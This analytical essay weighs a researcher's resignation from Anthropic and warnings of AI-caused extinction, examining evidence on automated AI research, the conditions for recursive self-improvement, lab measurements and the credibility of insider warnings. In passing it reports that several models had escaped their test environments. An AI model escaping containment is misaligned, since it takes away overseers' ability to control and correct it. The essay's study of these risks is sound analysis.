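Other sceptics see a smaller danger in the incidents of 2026. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, takes the Hugging Face attack as a sign that the near future will bring "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* likewise want tighter oversight without panic. Coxon agrees that current models can do nothing worse than this kind of harm. He and Newport disagree about the next few generations of models, and last summer's break-ins can't show which of them is right.

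### The charge that the warnings are irresponsible

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips train most frontier models, praised Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future. Hindustan Times reports that Huang called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Gold reports a similar charge by the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, who thinks technologists shouldn't spread this kind of fear. Huang has an obvious interest in more AI development, but Cantrill objects too and doesn't sell chips. If the predictions are wrong, they may frighten people for nothing and draw attention from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, the other dangers Harford mentions.

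Coxon's best defence is that he was telling the public what AI researchers already told one another. If the people building a technology believe it might kill everyone, hiding that belief from the public would surely be worse than reporting it. But this defence doesn't justify presenting the end of the decade as a date that someone had calculated.

Critics also ask for things that are hard to combine. Gold wants researchers to stop attaching numbers to their fears, while Tetlock, as Harford explains, complains that experts who don't give numbers and deadlines are too vague to hold to account. A researcher could satisfy both by describing the fear of extinction only in words and giving probabilities for nearer events that people can check, such as an AI completing a month-long research project by a certain date.

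### The charge that the warnings serve somebody's interests

Critics who suspect a hidden motive disagree about whose it is. Some say the AI companies benefit because talk of extinction makes their products sound powerful. The technology critic Paris Marx, whom Wennerberg quotes, calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that advertises those products and distracts from more ordinary harms. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, also blames the industry for the story.

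The claim that the warnings are marketing was easier to believe when they did the companies no harm. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that politicians answered the September warnings with calls for hearings and pauses, just as the labs needed fast growth to justify their valuations and sell shares to the public. As marketing, according to the article, the warnings would be "a massive failure". Coxon also had no Anthropic shares to gain from. The individual researchers may still benefit, since critics of AI companies can get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. Gizmodo reports that Coxon was considering independent commentary or work for an auditing body. He had more choices after the post than before it, but he had also given up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the world.

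The other account is that Coxon left as part of a coordinated campaign for strict global regulation, which would favour the largest firms. The economic part makes sense. A company with billions in revenue can easily pay for a $10 million safety audit that could bankrupt a start-up with twenty employees. Large companies in many industries have welcomed rules that their smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow.

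The publicity around Coxon's resignation was partly coordinated. According to Hindustan Times, he sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, and a network of researchers at nonprofits quickly amplified what he said. Some of those nonprofits' funders have links to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their time and money and have long worried about AI. Coxon also gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted. But he says he decided to leave on his own and asked for advice afterwards. Planning the publicity for a resignation is sensible, and it is not evidence that his fears are false or that a company arranged the resignation.

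The supposed aim also fits badly with what he asked for. Rules that slow self-improving AI would apply first to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because they are closest to building it. A start-up with twenty employees isn't training a model that could design its successor. The charge is stronger against licensing or auditing rules that cover every developer, but supporters of pacing could answer it by exempting small models.

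Zvi calls the attacks on effective altruism and AI safety groups ad hominem. He is right when it comes to the published forecasts, because their arithmetic doesn't depend on who funded it. But outsiders have to take some claims partly on trust, such as Coxon's reports of what colleagues said in private or METR's descriptions of evidence that Anthropic has redacted. For those claims, it is reasonable to ask who is speaking and what they stand to gain.

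## Is AI research close to running without people?

The forecasts for 2027 and Coxon's case for a decisive year or two both depend on AI taking over the research that improves AI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "We are now, like, in the singularity", meaning that machines had begun to speed up their own development. The Axios article that quotes him, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, adds that people still chose the research goals and checked the results. These statements are compatible, since AI can speed up research that people still direct. By that autumn, the labs had published plenty of evidence that AI was helping with research, but very little to show what *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls a "reliable, sustained, highly autonomous improvement process".

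### How the loop works

Better models help researchers find better training methods, which produce still better models. Most technologies have some feedback of this kind, such as engineers using computers to design computers, but their progress doesn't explode. The loop accelerates only if better models speed up research more than the growing difficulty of finding and testing new ideas slows it down.

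Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this as a condition. They track algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a lab can reach the same capability with half the computing. Suppose that efficiency rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

a + (b × c) > 1

Here a is the percentage change in yearly improvement caused directly by having more past discoveries to build on, or fewer easy ones left. Model capability rises by b per cent, and each 1% of extra capability raises yearly improvement by c per cent. The threshold is 1 because when a quantity is 1% larger, its yearly increase must also be 1% larger to keep the same percentage growth rate.

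If the total is below 1 and the lab has a fixed number of staff and computers, efficiency keeps improving but its growth rate falls. At exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. Above 1, it rises with each improvement. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the value of a on its own is well below 1, which is why those industries need more and more researchers to keep improving at the same pace. Earlier studies found the same for AI software. An explosion would therefore have to come from b × c, the help that better models give to research.

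Full automation and runaway progress are therefore different things. Cunningham and colleagues show that a machine able to design better machines might not cause an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. AI could do every research job in a lab while the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the AI's abilities. Progress could also accelerate considerably while human researchers are still needed. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking this possibility.

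The condition also assumes that staff and computing stay fixed, but both are growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that frontier labs' staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the supply of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. Progress can be very fast, and even speed up for a while, because companies are spending more. An outsider who sees an acceleration has to work out how much of it would continue if spending stopped growing.

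### The bottleneck arithmetic

Even a very capable AI speeds up only the parts of research that it can do. If it makes a share p of the work k times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. Suppose AI makes 80% of research ten times faster. Work that used to take 100 days would then take 28, with 20 days for the part AI doesn't speed up and 8 for the rest. That is about 3.6 times faster overall. Even if the 80% took no time at all, the work would still take 20 days, which is only five times faster.

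| Share of research that AI can't speed up | The rest runs 10 times faster | The rest runs 100 times faster | The rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Compressing "decades" of progress into months, as Coxon describes, would mean at least 20 years of progress in one year, or a 20-fold speedup. That is impossible if more than 5% of the work cannot be sped up. If 3% cannot be sped up, the other 97% has to run about 49 times faster.

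Experiments are the most obvious limit on how much automation could speed up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs and 90% on experimental work. A researcher who thinks a hundred times faster still has to wait for experiments to finish running. Research could also be held up by a shortage of good data, or by AI's lack of human judgement about what is worth trying, if it doesn't acquire it.

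But the formula treats these shares as fixed, and a lab would rearrange its work if research labour became abundant while chips stayed scarce. It could plan each experiment more carefully, try ideas on smaller models first, and stop bad runs earlier. Erdil disagrees with Kokotajlo and Christiano largely about how much such changes could make up for the shortage of chips. Two of Cunningham's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, had earlier tried to estimate how well research labour can replace experimental computing, but the results were inconclusive. A lab can also use the revenue from better models to buy more chips, but that feedback loop is slower than one that works through better software.

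### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic's most direct measure is its R&D Automation Index, which it published in September 2026. The company rates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. In August, Claude "led" 26% of the work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index would rise if newer models rated the same work more generously.

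Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But half a year of data that starts near zero can fit many curves, including ones that flatten when the easier work runs out. If the 26% of the work that Claude led took no time and AI did nothing for the rest, research would run only 1.35 times faster. Any larger effect has to come from AI helping people with the work they still lead.

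According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of recent system cards, the reports that labs publish with new models, AI models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, where the goal is to make training code run faster and the score is based on its running time. But the models often fail at complex debugging. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though this doesn't show that they made more discoveries.

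In informal Slack polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's. In its May review, METR had objected to the sample size and wording of an earlier Anthropic survey, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

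The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the investigation that led the AI Futures team to move its dates. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

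METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

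Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's other reasons for caution. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. These doubts make the twofold estimate less certain, but they don't make it likely that there was no speedup. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If compute kept growing at its old pace and had supplied half of the earlier progress, methods must have improved three times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress.

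AI's share of the acceleration is harder to pin down. METR thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Applying its guess of 80% to a doubling, on a logarithmic scale, gives

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

which is the factor the AI Futures team used. A factor of 1.7 is compatible with the staff's twelvefold claims. If AI made 46% of the research process twelve times faster and didn't help with the other 54%, the whole would run 1.7 times faster. So the employees could be right about their own work even though the company is moving less than twice as fast because of AI.

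Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI sped up its research had moved closer to twofold over the previous months. The public version of its August risk report said the speed-up was considerable but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version expressed less certainty that the speed-up was below twofold. Its central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration driven by AI, though Zvi reports that the card put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR got a higher number partly because it included newer, unreleased models.

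The Opus 5.5 finding could still be correct, because METR's doubling includes every cause and the part due to AI is less than a factor of two. The difference matters to Anthropic, which has an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

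METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. A bottleneck that would prevent a twentyfold speed-up is also easy to miss when research is only twice as fast. If 5% of the original work can't be sped up, it takes up only 10% of the time at twice the original speed, and nobody would regard it as the main problem. At twenty times the original speed, it takes up all of the time. METR's observation therefore makes a threefold speed-up in 2027 more plausible, but it is weak evidence for the compression Coxon described.

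Anthropic's models had not taken over the most important work either. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, responded to METR in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, including that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

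### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also warned that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as its figures for agent use.

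OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November in a second report, also titled *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026). It estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The "intern" can evidently do some tasks that take days, but a month after OpenAI announced it, the agents were still failing at most tasks in both groups.

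Success also depended heavily on the task. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run and 35% of those to launch one. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, gives 29% for building the environments in which models train and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI acknowledged that researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents. The success rate would rise without any better model if researchers learned to hand over only what agents do well, and it would understate the true improvement if they handed over harder tasks.

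With about 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges, the success curve that METR uses for time horizons gives a 50% horizon for research inside OpenAI of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is one doubling every five months, close to the rates that forecasters assume, but from a much lower level than the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Mythos Preview. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are rough because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than the ones it is based on, but they agree with Naam's finding of slow growth at 80% success.

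The same data can support either side, because the 50% horizon has more than doubled since March while the 80% horizon has barely changed. The 80% horizon is the better guide where people have to check every answer, and OpenAI's staff gave some reason to prefer it. Infobae reports in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) that they complained of "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone spends a large amount of computing on it.

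By October, each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent shifts a day, eleven times as much as in May. At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day. Yet on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, its frontier models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the whole field since late 2024. The extra agent work of the autumn may mostly affect later models, but the comparison shows that higher usage alone is weak evidence of faster progress. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* makes the same point about OpenAI's counts of research activity.

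In one survey, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what their team would give up for three months to keep its coding agents, which is a better question than how productive they feel. The median answer was 40% of the team's people or 30% of its computing. If 60 people with agents are worth as much to a team as 100 without them, the agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. That is far below Anthropic's twelvefold figure and matches the estimate derived from METR's report. The staff were also less willing to give up computing than colleagues, which suggests that chips are already the scarcer input. The answers are hypothetical, but Cunningham and colleagues had recommended asking managers a similar question, because comparing people with computing gives some idea of where the bottleneck is.

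People still had most of the important ideas. Pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Post-training and safety researchers credited people with every idea they named for both models. Two months is too short to establish a trend, and the change appeared in only one area of research. But that area was pretraining, where a better idea improves everything built on top of it. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

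Kirgis and colleagues tested the missing ability more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave a similar result. Two papers are a tiny sample, the original authors may have been hard on answers that differed from their own, and the labs have since released stronger models. Still, the agents failed to judge which results are worth having, the same ability that OpenAI's staff say is lacking. If that judgement makes up even a tenth of research and doesn't improve, automation can speed up research at most tenfold.

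### The chart that Coxon called insane

On 13 November, Coxon gave a further reason for leaving Anthropic, writing on X that a slide in the company's presentation to investors had been a major factor. According to Infobae, the slide shows Anthropic's compute multiplier for pretraining on code as a line from July 2024 to October 2026. In the video of the presentation, co-founder Tom Brown explains that these savings in training compute build on one another.

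The line extends a month past Coxon's resignation, so he must have been reacting to an earlier version or to the data behind it. He said he wished he could discuss the absolute figures but would keep to his confidentiality agreement.

The slide's vertical axis has no numbers, so readers can't see those figures or tell how much Anthropic has improved. The axis is logarithmic, so steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line, and a rising growth rate as a line that bends upwards. Coxon called the progress "superexponential", and that kind of acceleration would be visible even without the numbers.

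The footnote is a bigger problem, because it says the points are only illustrative and that Anthropic placed them using internal approximations. Omar Khattab, a computer scientist at MIT, said this made the chart literally empty of content. Thariq, who had worked on Claude Code at Anthropic until October, replied that the wording was standard legal text and that people should take the chart seriously. He may well be right that the wording is standard, but readers without the data can't tell whether it is also accurate. If the points are approximate, the bend in the curve is approximate too. Anthropic was also about to sell shares and had an obvious interest in an impressive curve. The company did not comment on the image, and Infobae notes that one website could not independently confirm where the slide came from.

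Coxon thought that Mythos, the model that had seemed like a leap in the spring, fit the existing trend, and that Anthropic could already retrain it with a fraction of the original computing power. He wrote that improvements in algorithms were about to be automated, and he asked for a pause on the most advanced models in 2027. However, he conceded that the chart doesn't strictly imply a software-only intelligence explosion, one driven by better methods without more chips.

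That concession is correct, and it removes most of the chart's value as evidence about 2027. A multiplier can rise faster and faster because a lab has hired more researchers and bought more chips for experiments, and Anthropic did both. To show that the loop was closing, the chart would need a second line for research effort, showing whether each unit of effort was achieving more. The chart also covers only pretraining on code, which is one of the easier things to measure and improve.

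The presentation is better evidence of what Anthropic wants. Brown told investors that multipliers could come even faster as the company approaches recursive self-improvement, with Claude discovering them itself. Zvi read the company's share prospectus and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that "closing the loop" is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. This supports Coxon's claim that the company was planning for self-improvement.

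Labs could publish more useful information without revealing their methods. Zvi reports that OpenAI has since shared its base models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, over time and proposed it as a way to track progress. Outsiders can use such figures to look for a change in the trend themselves, though they would still need to know how much computing and effort went into each model.

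### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the loop from public data. They rewrote their condition as a product of quantities that somebody could in principle measure:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort, which includes people and computing. They assumed that both were tripling each year, which gives a return of 1. For the effect of efficiency on capability they used 6.5, on a scale where tenfold better efficiency adds about 15 points to the Epoch index. To pass the threshold, one extra point on the index must then raise research productivity by at least

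1 / 6.5 ≈ 15%

From reported gains in engineers' productivity, they estimated that the actual figure had been about 9% since coding agents appeared, so the loop was about 60% as strong as it needed to be. At 15 index points a year, a return of 9% per point multiplies research productivity by about 3.6 annually, while 15% would multiply it by about 8.

The authors call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the answer depends on assumptions that nobody can check well. They list several published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. The table shows the threshold each estimate implies if the calculation's other inputs stay the same.

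| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold (the value they used) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the 9% is already enough for a self-sustaining acceleration to have begun. Other errors in the assumptions could mean the threshold is higher. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that agents were still a small part of total spending, but OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort was in fact growing fivefold a year, the labs were getting less from each unit of it, and the threshold would be about 23%. The 9% may also be too high, because it relies on engineers' reports, and faster engineers don't create more computing for experiments.

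The 9% was probably rising, however. Cunningham and colleagues say there is ample evidence that the return has been increasing, and their model does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their result is also compatible with METR's. METR measured an acceleration at a company that was constantly adding people, chips and agents, whereas Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the acceleration would continue if those inputs stopped growing. A lab can double its pace well before its acceleration could continue without growing inputs, and it may never reach that point.

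Progress that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with algorithms whose results are easy to check, which could cause a growth spurt that ends when other parts of the research hold it back. Some of the easy parts can also improve only so much. If a piece of training code already uses half of a chip's capacity, no AI can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

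The acceleration might also be narrow. A loop needs models that are good at improving algorithms, and they could become superhuman at that, and at much of mathematics and coding, without improving nearly as much at work that is hard to check. Coxon's fear also depends on these broader abilities, because he thinks only a system that can outsmart people could cause extinction. The authors acknowledge that the narrow skill might eventually produce the broad ones. How quickly that happens may depend on data from outside the lab, which faster research on algorithms would not supply.

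## How much a resignation tells an outsider

Much of the evidence on automated research stays inside the labs, and Coxon had seen some of it. His resignation is evidence that he saw something bad, but only if people are more likely to quit and warn when there is something bad to see. Some would do so anyway, because they were afraid before they took the job or had fallen out with their employer.

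### What insiders can see

Lab staff know about new models before the public does. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns*, reports that OpenAI told journalists on 8 September that it had begun training, on 28 August, a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra. Astra had only just come out, and outsiders were still working out what it could do.

Staff also see the company's own measurements. Pretraining researchers such as Coxon see them especially early, because labs usually try a new training method on small models and use the results to estimate how a large one will perform. Anthropic's compute-multiplier chart has no numbers on its vertical axis, but Coxon evidently knows some of them.

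Much of what Coxon reported was colleagues' private opinions, which are harder for an outsider to learn. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. But he denies having revealed any secrets, and Gizmodo quotes him telling TIME that people need only look at the chief executives' public statements. If all of this is true, outsiders learned at most that the leaders are more frightened than they sound.

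An insider's advantage is smaller on questions further from present models. Nobody at Anthropic has worked with a superintelligence, and employees there don't learn from their jobs whether governments will act.

### How long a capability stays inside

A few documented cases give some idea of how far ahead insiders are.

| What insiders knew | When it existed inside | When outsiders learned of it | Delay |
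|---|---|---|---|
| What GPT-4 could do | OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 | Release in March 2023 | 7 months |
| The reasoning research that apparently led to o1 | By November 2023, when Reuters reported on a project called Q* | Release in September 2024 | At least 10 months |
| That OpenAI was training a model stronger than Astra | 28 August 2026 | Press briefing on 8 September 2026 | 11 days |
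| How Anthropic's pretraining on code was improving | From July 2024 | Investor presentation in autumn 2026, without figures | Over two years for the oldest points |

The delays differ so much that an average would mean little. For a finished model, about half a year is a reasonable guess. Companies announce some things early for attention, but keep training methods secret as long as they can so that competitors can't copy them.

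If time horizons double every four months, an internal model with a seven-month lead can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long as the public one can. An outsider who knows the trend and the usual delay can correct for that lead, and will forecast the same date as an insider as long as the trend continues.

Inside knowledge is most useful when the trend is changing, because staff find out several months before everyone else. Coxon may have been in that position, since he describes Anthropic's progress as superexponential. But outsiders didn't have to rely on him for long, because METR published its findings on Anthropic's acceleration in early November, two months after he quit. Staff who see a trend change half a year early also can't tell from that how it will look in 2029.

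### What people who leave are allowed to say

Until May 2024, outsiders could learn very little from the silence of people who had left OpenAI. That month the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the company's exit agreement. Futurism quotes her finding that it forbade former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned by staying long enough. For many, these were probably worth millions of dollars.

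Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces Altman's reply, in which he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in the documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Piper then obtained more documents, which, according to Business Insider, showed that in April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that handles OpenAI's equity, and that those papers gave the company sweeping powers. His signature makes it harder to believe that he didn't know about the provision, though it doesn't prove that he had read the relevant passages. A California employment lawyer called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

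OpenAI soon told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released nearly all of them from their promise not to criticise the company. The exceptions were people whose agreements had both sides make that promise, reportedly including Sutskever. His public silence about OpenAI's safety work is therefore weak evidence that he was satisfied with it.

Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. Its standard severance agreements used to include a promise not to criticise the company, and some of those agreements were confidential. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had never tied the promise to vested equity, and that anyone who had signed was now free to say they had.

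The dispute led almost directly to *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in June 2024. Kokotajlo and Saunders were among them. Six people signed anonymously, including all the signatories who still worked at OpenAI.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about what their systems can do and the risks they pose, but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from doing it. Whistleblower laws help little because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and building a dangerous AI system is usually legal.

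They asked companies to make four commitments:

1. Not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
2. To set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert body.
3. To let staff raise such concerns in public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after every other route has failed.

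OpenAI had announced a new Safety and Security Committee the week before. VentureBeat, which reprinted the letter, notes that the committee included many of OpenAI's board members. That may explain why the signatories wanted an independent body as well.

The letter describes risks up to human extinction but gives no dates, so it is no more evidence for a short timeline than Leike's resignation was. It matters here because two years later Coxon could call Anthropic irresponsible, which the old OpenAI terms would have made very expensive, but his confidentiality agreement kept him from publishing the company's internal figures.

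Public warnings are therefore vague partly because the precise details are confidential. A researcher with alarming measurements would have to publish much the same post as one with only a bad feeling. It would be unfair to conclude that Coxon has no figures because he doesn't give any, but readers can't give him credit for figures they haven't seen.

### Who leaves, and who gets noticed

People who already fear AI are more likely to apply to a lab that talks about the danger. Former OpenAI staff who were worried about safety founded Anthropic, and Coxon had feared AI since his schooldays. The fear he found among his colleagues may come as much from who was hired as from anything they saw at work. According to International Business Times Australia, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher who backed Coxon, said that thinking about how to stop AI from killing everyone was "literally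 my day job". Few people would take that job unless they already thought the danger was serious.

Selection can also make lab staff less worried than experts elsewhere, because some people refuse to do work they consider too dangerous and others leave when they come to see it that way. Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI at Anthropic, wrote that the company's more senior employees tend to be more concerned. That might be because they know more, or because they joined when Anthropic was small and attracted mainly people who cared about safety.

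Most people who leave a lab are changing jobs. Financial Express describes a seemingly endless series of departures before the share sales of 2026, which most headlines treated as business news. An engineer who leaves for a start-up and thinks AI is going fine has no reason to post about it, and a newspaper has no reason to report it. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the labs employ 10,000 people and a tenth leave each year. If 20 of those 1,000 issue a warning, they are 2% of those who left. The other 980 could be content, cautious or still bound by a promise, and their silence doesn't show which.

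The size of the audience is an even worse guide. Coxon attributed the attention his post received mainly to its timing, just after several models had escaped their test environments. Some of the coverage also overstated his experience. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reported that he had spent three years at Anthropic, when he had spent four months there.

All this makes a single resignation very weak evidence that danger is near. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there would be 5 resignations with a public warning in an average year if the danger were far off, and 20 if it were near. If the resignations are independent of one another,

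P(at least one in a year) = 1 − e^(−average number)

The chance that at least one researcher will quit and warn of the danger is 99.3% if the danger is far off and almost exactly 100% if it is near. Because such a resignation is nearly certain either way, a reader who thought there was a 10% chance that the danger was near should raise that to only 10.1% after hearing of one.

The number of resignations says much more. With n of them in a year, the evidence favours "near" over "far" by a factor of

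(20 / 5)^n × e^(−(20 − 5)) = 4^n × e^(−15)

| Resignations with a warning in the year | Factor in favour of "near" | Chance of "near", starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3% |
| 11 | 1.3 | 12% |
| 12 | 5 | 36% |
| 15 | 330 | 97% |

Eight warnings in a year would be reassuring in this example, because the reader expected about 20 if the danger were near. The probability that the danger is near also changes implausibly fast, from 3% to 36% with two more resignations, because the example assumes that the reader knows both averages exactly, and nobody does. If the labs employed twice as many people, both averages would double, to 10 and 40, and 12 resignations would be strong evidence against the danger being near.

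The best-known departures include seven from 2024 and nine from 2026, but the labs' staff grew much faster than that. If staff numbers doubled each year, which is at the low end of the growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite for 2023 to 2025, departures per employee fell by about two-thirds. The count of departures is rough, because it includes only famous cases, one of which was a dismissal, and 2026 isn't over. Criticizing OpenAI also became easier after it dropped its exit terms, which should have led to more warnings even if the danger hadn't changed. And the cases aren't independent, since Benton spoke up partly because Coxon had. These figures therefore can't show that insiders had become more likely to quit and warn, even though the September cluster felt like a wave.

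### What they stood to gain or lose

Kokotajlo made the clearest sacrifice. When he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in April 2024, he expected to lose vested equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth, by his own account. OpenAI later let him keep it, but he couldn't have known that when he decided. His refusal is very good evidence that he was sincere but much weaker evidence that he was right, since people sometimes give up a fortune for a mistaken belief.

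Coxon gave up his unvested shares when he left Anthropic after four months, because employees have to stay six months before any of their equity vests. Axios quotes him as saying he no longer has anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His first shares would have vested in early November, about ten days before Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) reports that the sale made most of his former colleagues multimillionaires.

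A commentary in Fortune (2026) praises Coxon for acting on his beliefs at a financial loss, and argues that the loss shields him from the charge of profiting. It does shield him from the charge of promoting Anthropic for money, but he still owned shares in OpenAI, which The Standard reports was valued at $1.25 trillion in a November funding round and planned to go public in 2027. Those shares could rise if investors took from his warnings only that AI will soon be superhuman, but would probably fall if governments halted the most advanced models, as he asks. His demands therefore go against his financial interest, though his description of the technology may not.

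According to NDTV, Reich asked Coxon at Stanford on 9 November whether his OpenAI stake undermined his credibility. Coxon answered, "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money," and added that he would donate the money if he thought it would change anything. When Reich suggested that giving it away might give him more moral credibility, Coxon agreed but said Reich could also stop asking. Coxon has not disclosed how many shares he has or what they are worth.

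A few days later, after ridicule on social media, he promised to give all the proceeds to AI safety organisations. He hasn't named them, and outsiders can't check whether he keeps the promise until he sells.

The exchange doesn't show that he disbelieves his own warning. Some people took it as proof, reasoning that somebody who expects to die by 2030 should have little use for money, but he says only that AI could kill everyone by then. A person who put the risk at 30% would still want savings for the 70% chance that it didn't happen. Selling the shares would also only pass them to another investor, which wouldn't make AI safer. The episode does show that he likes money and is bad at answering questions about it, but neither has much to do with whether 2027 is decisive.

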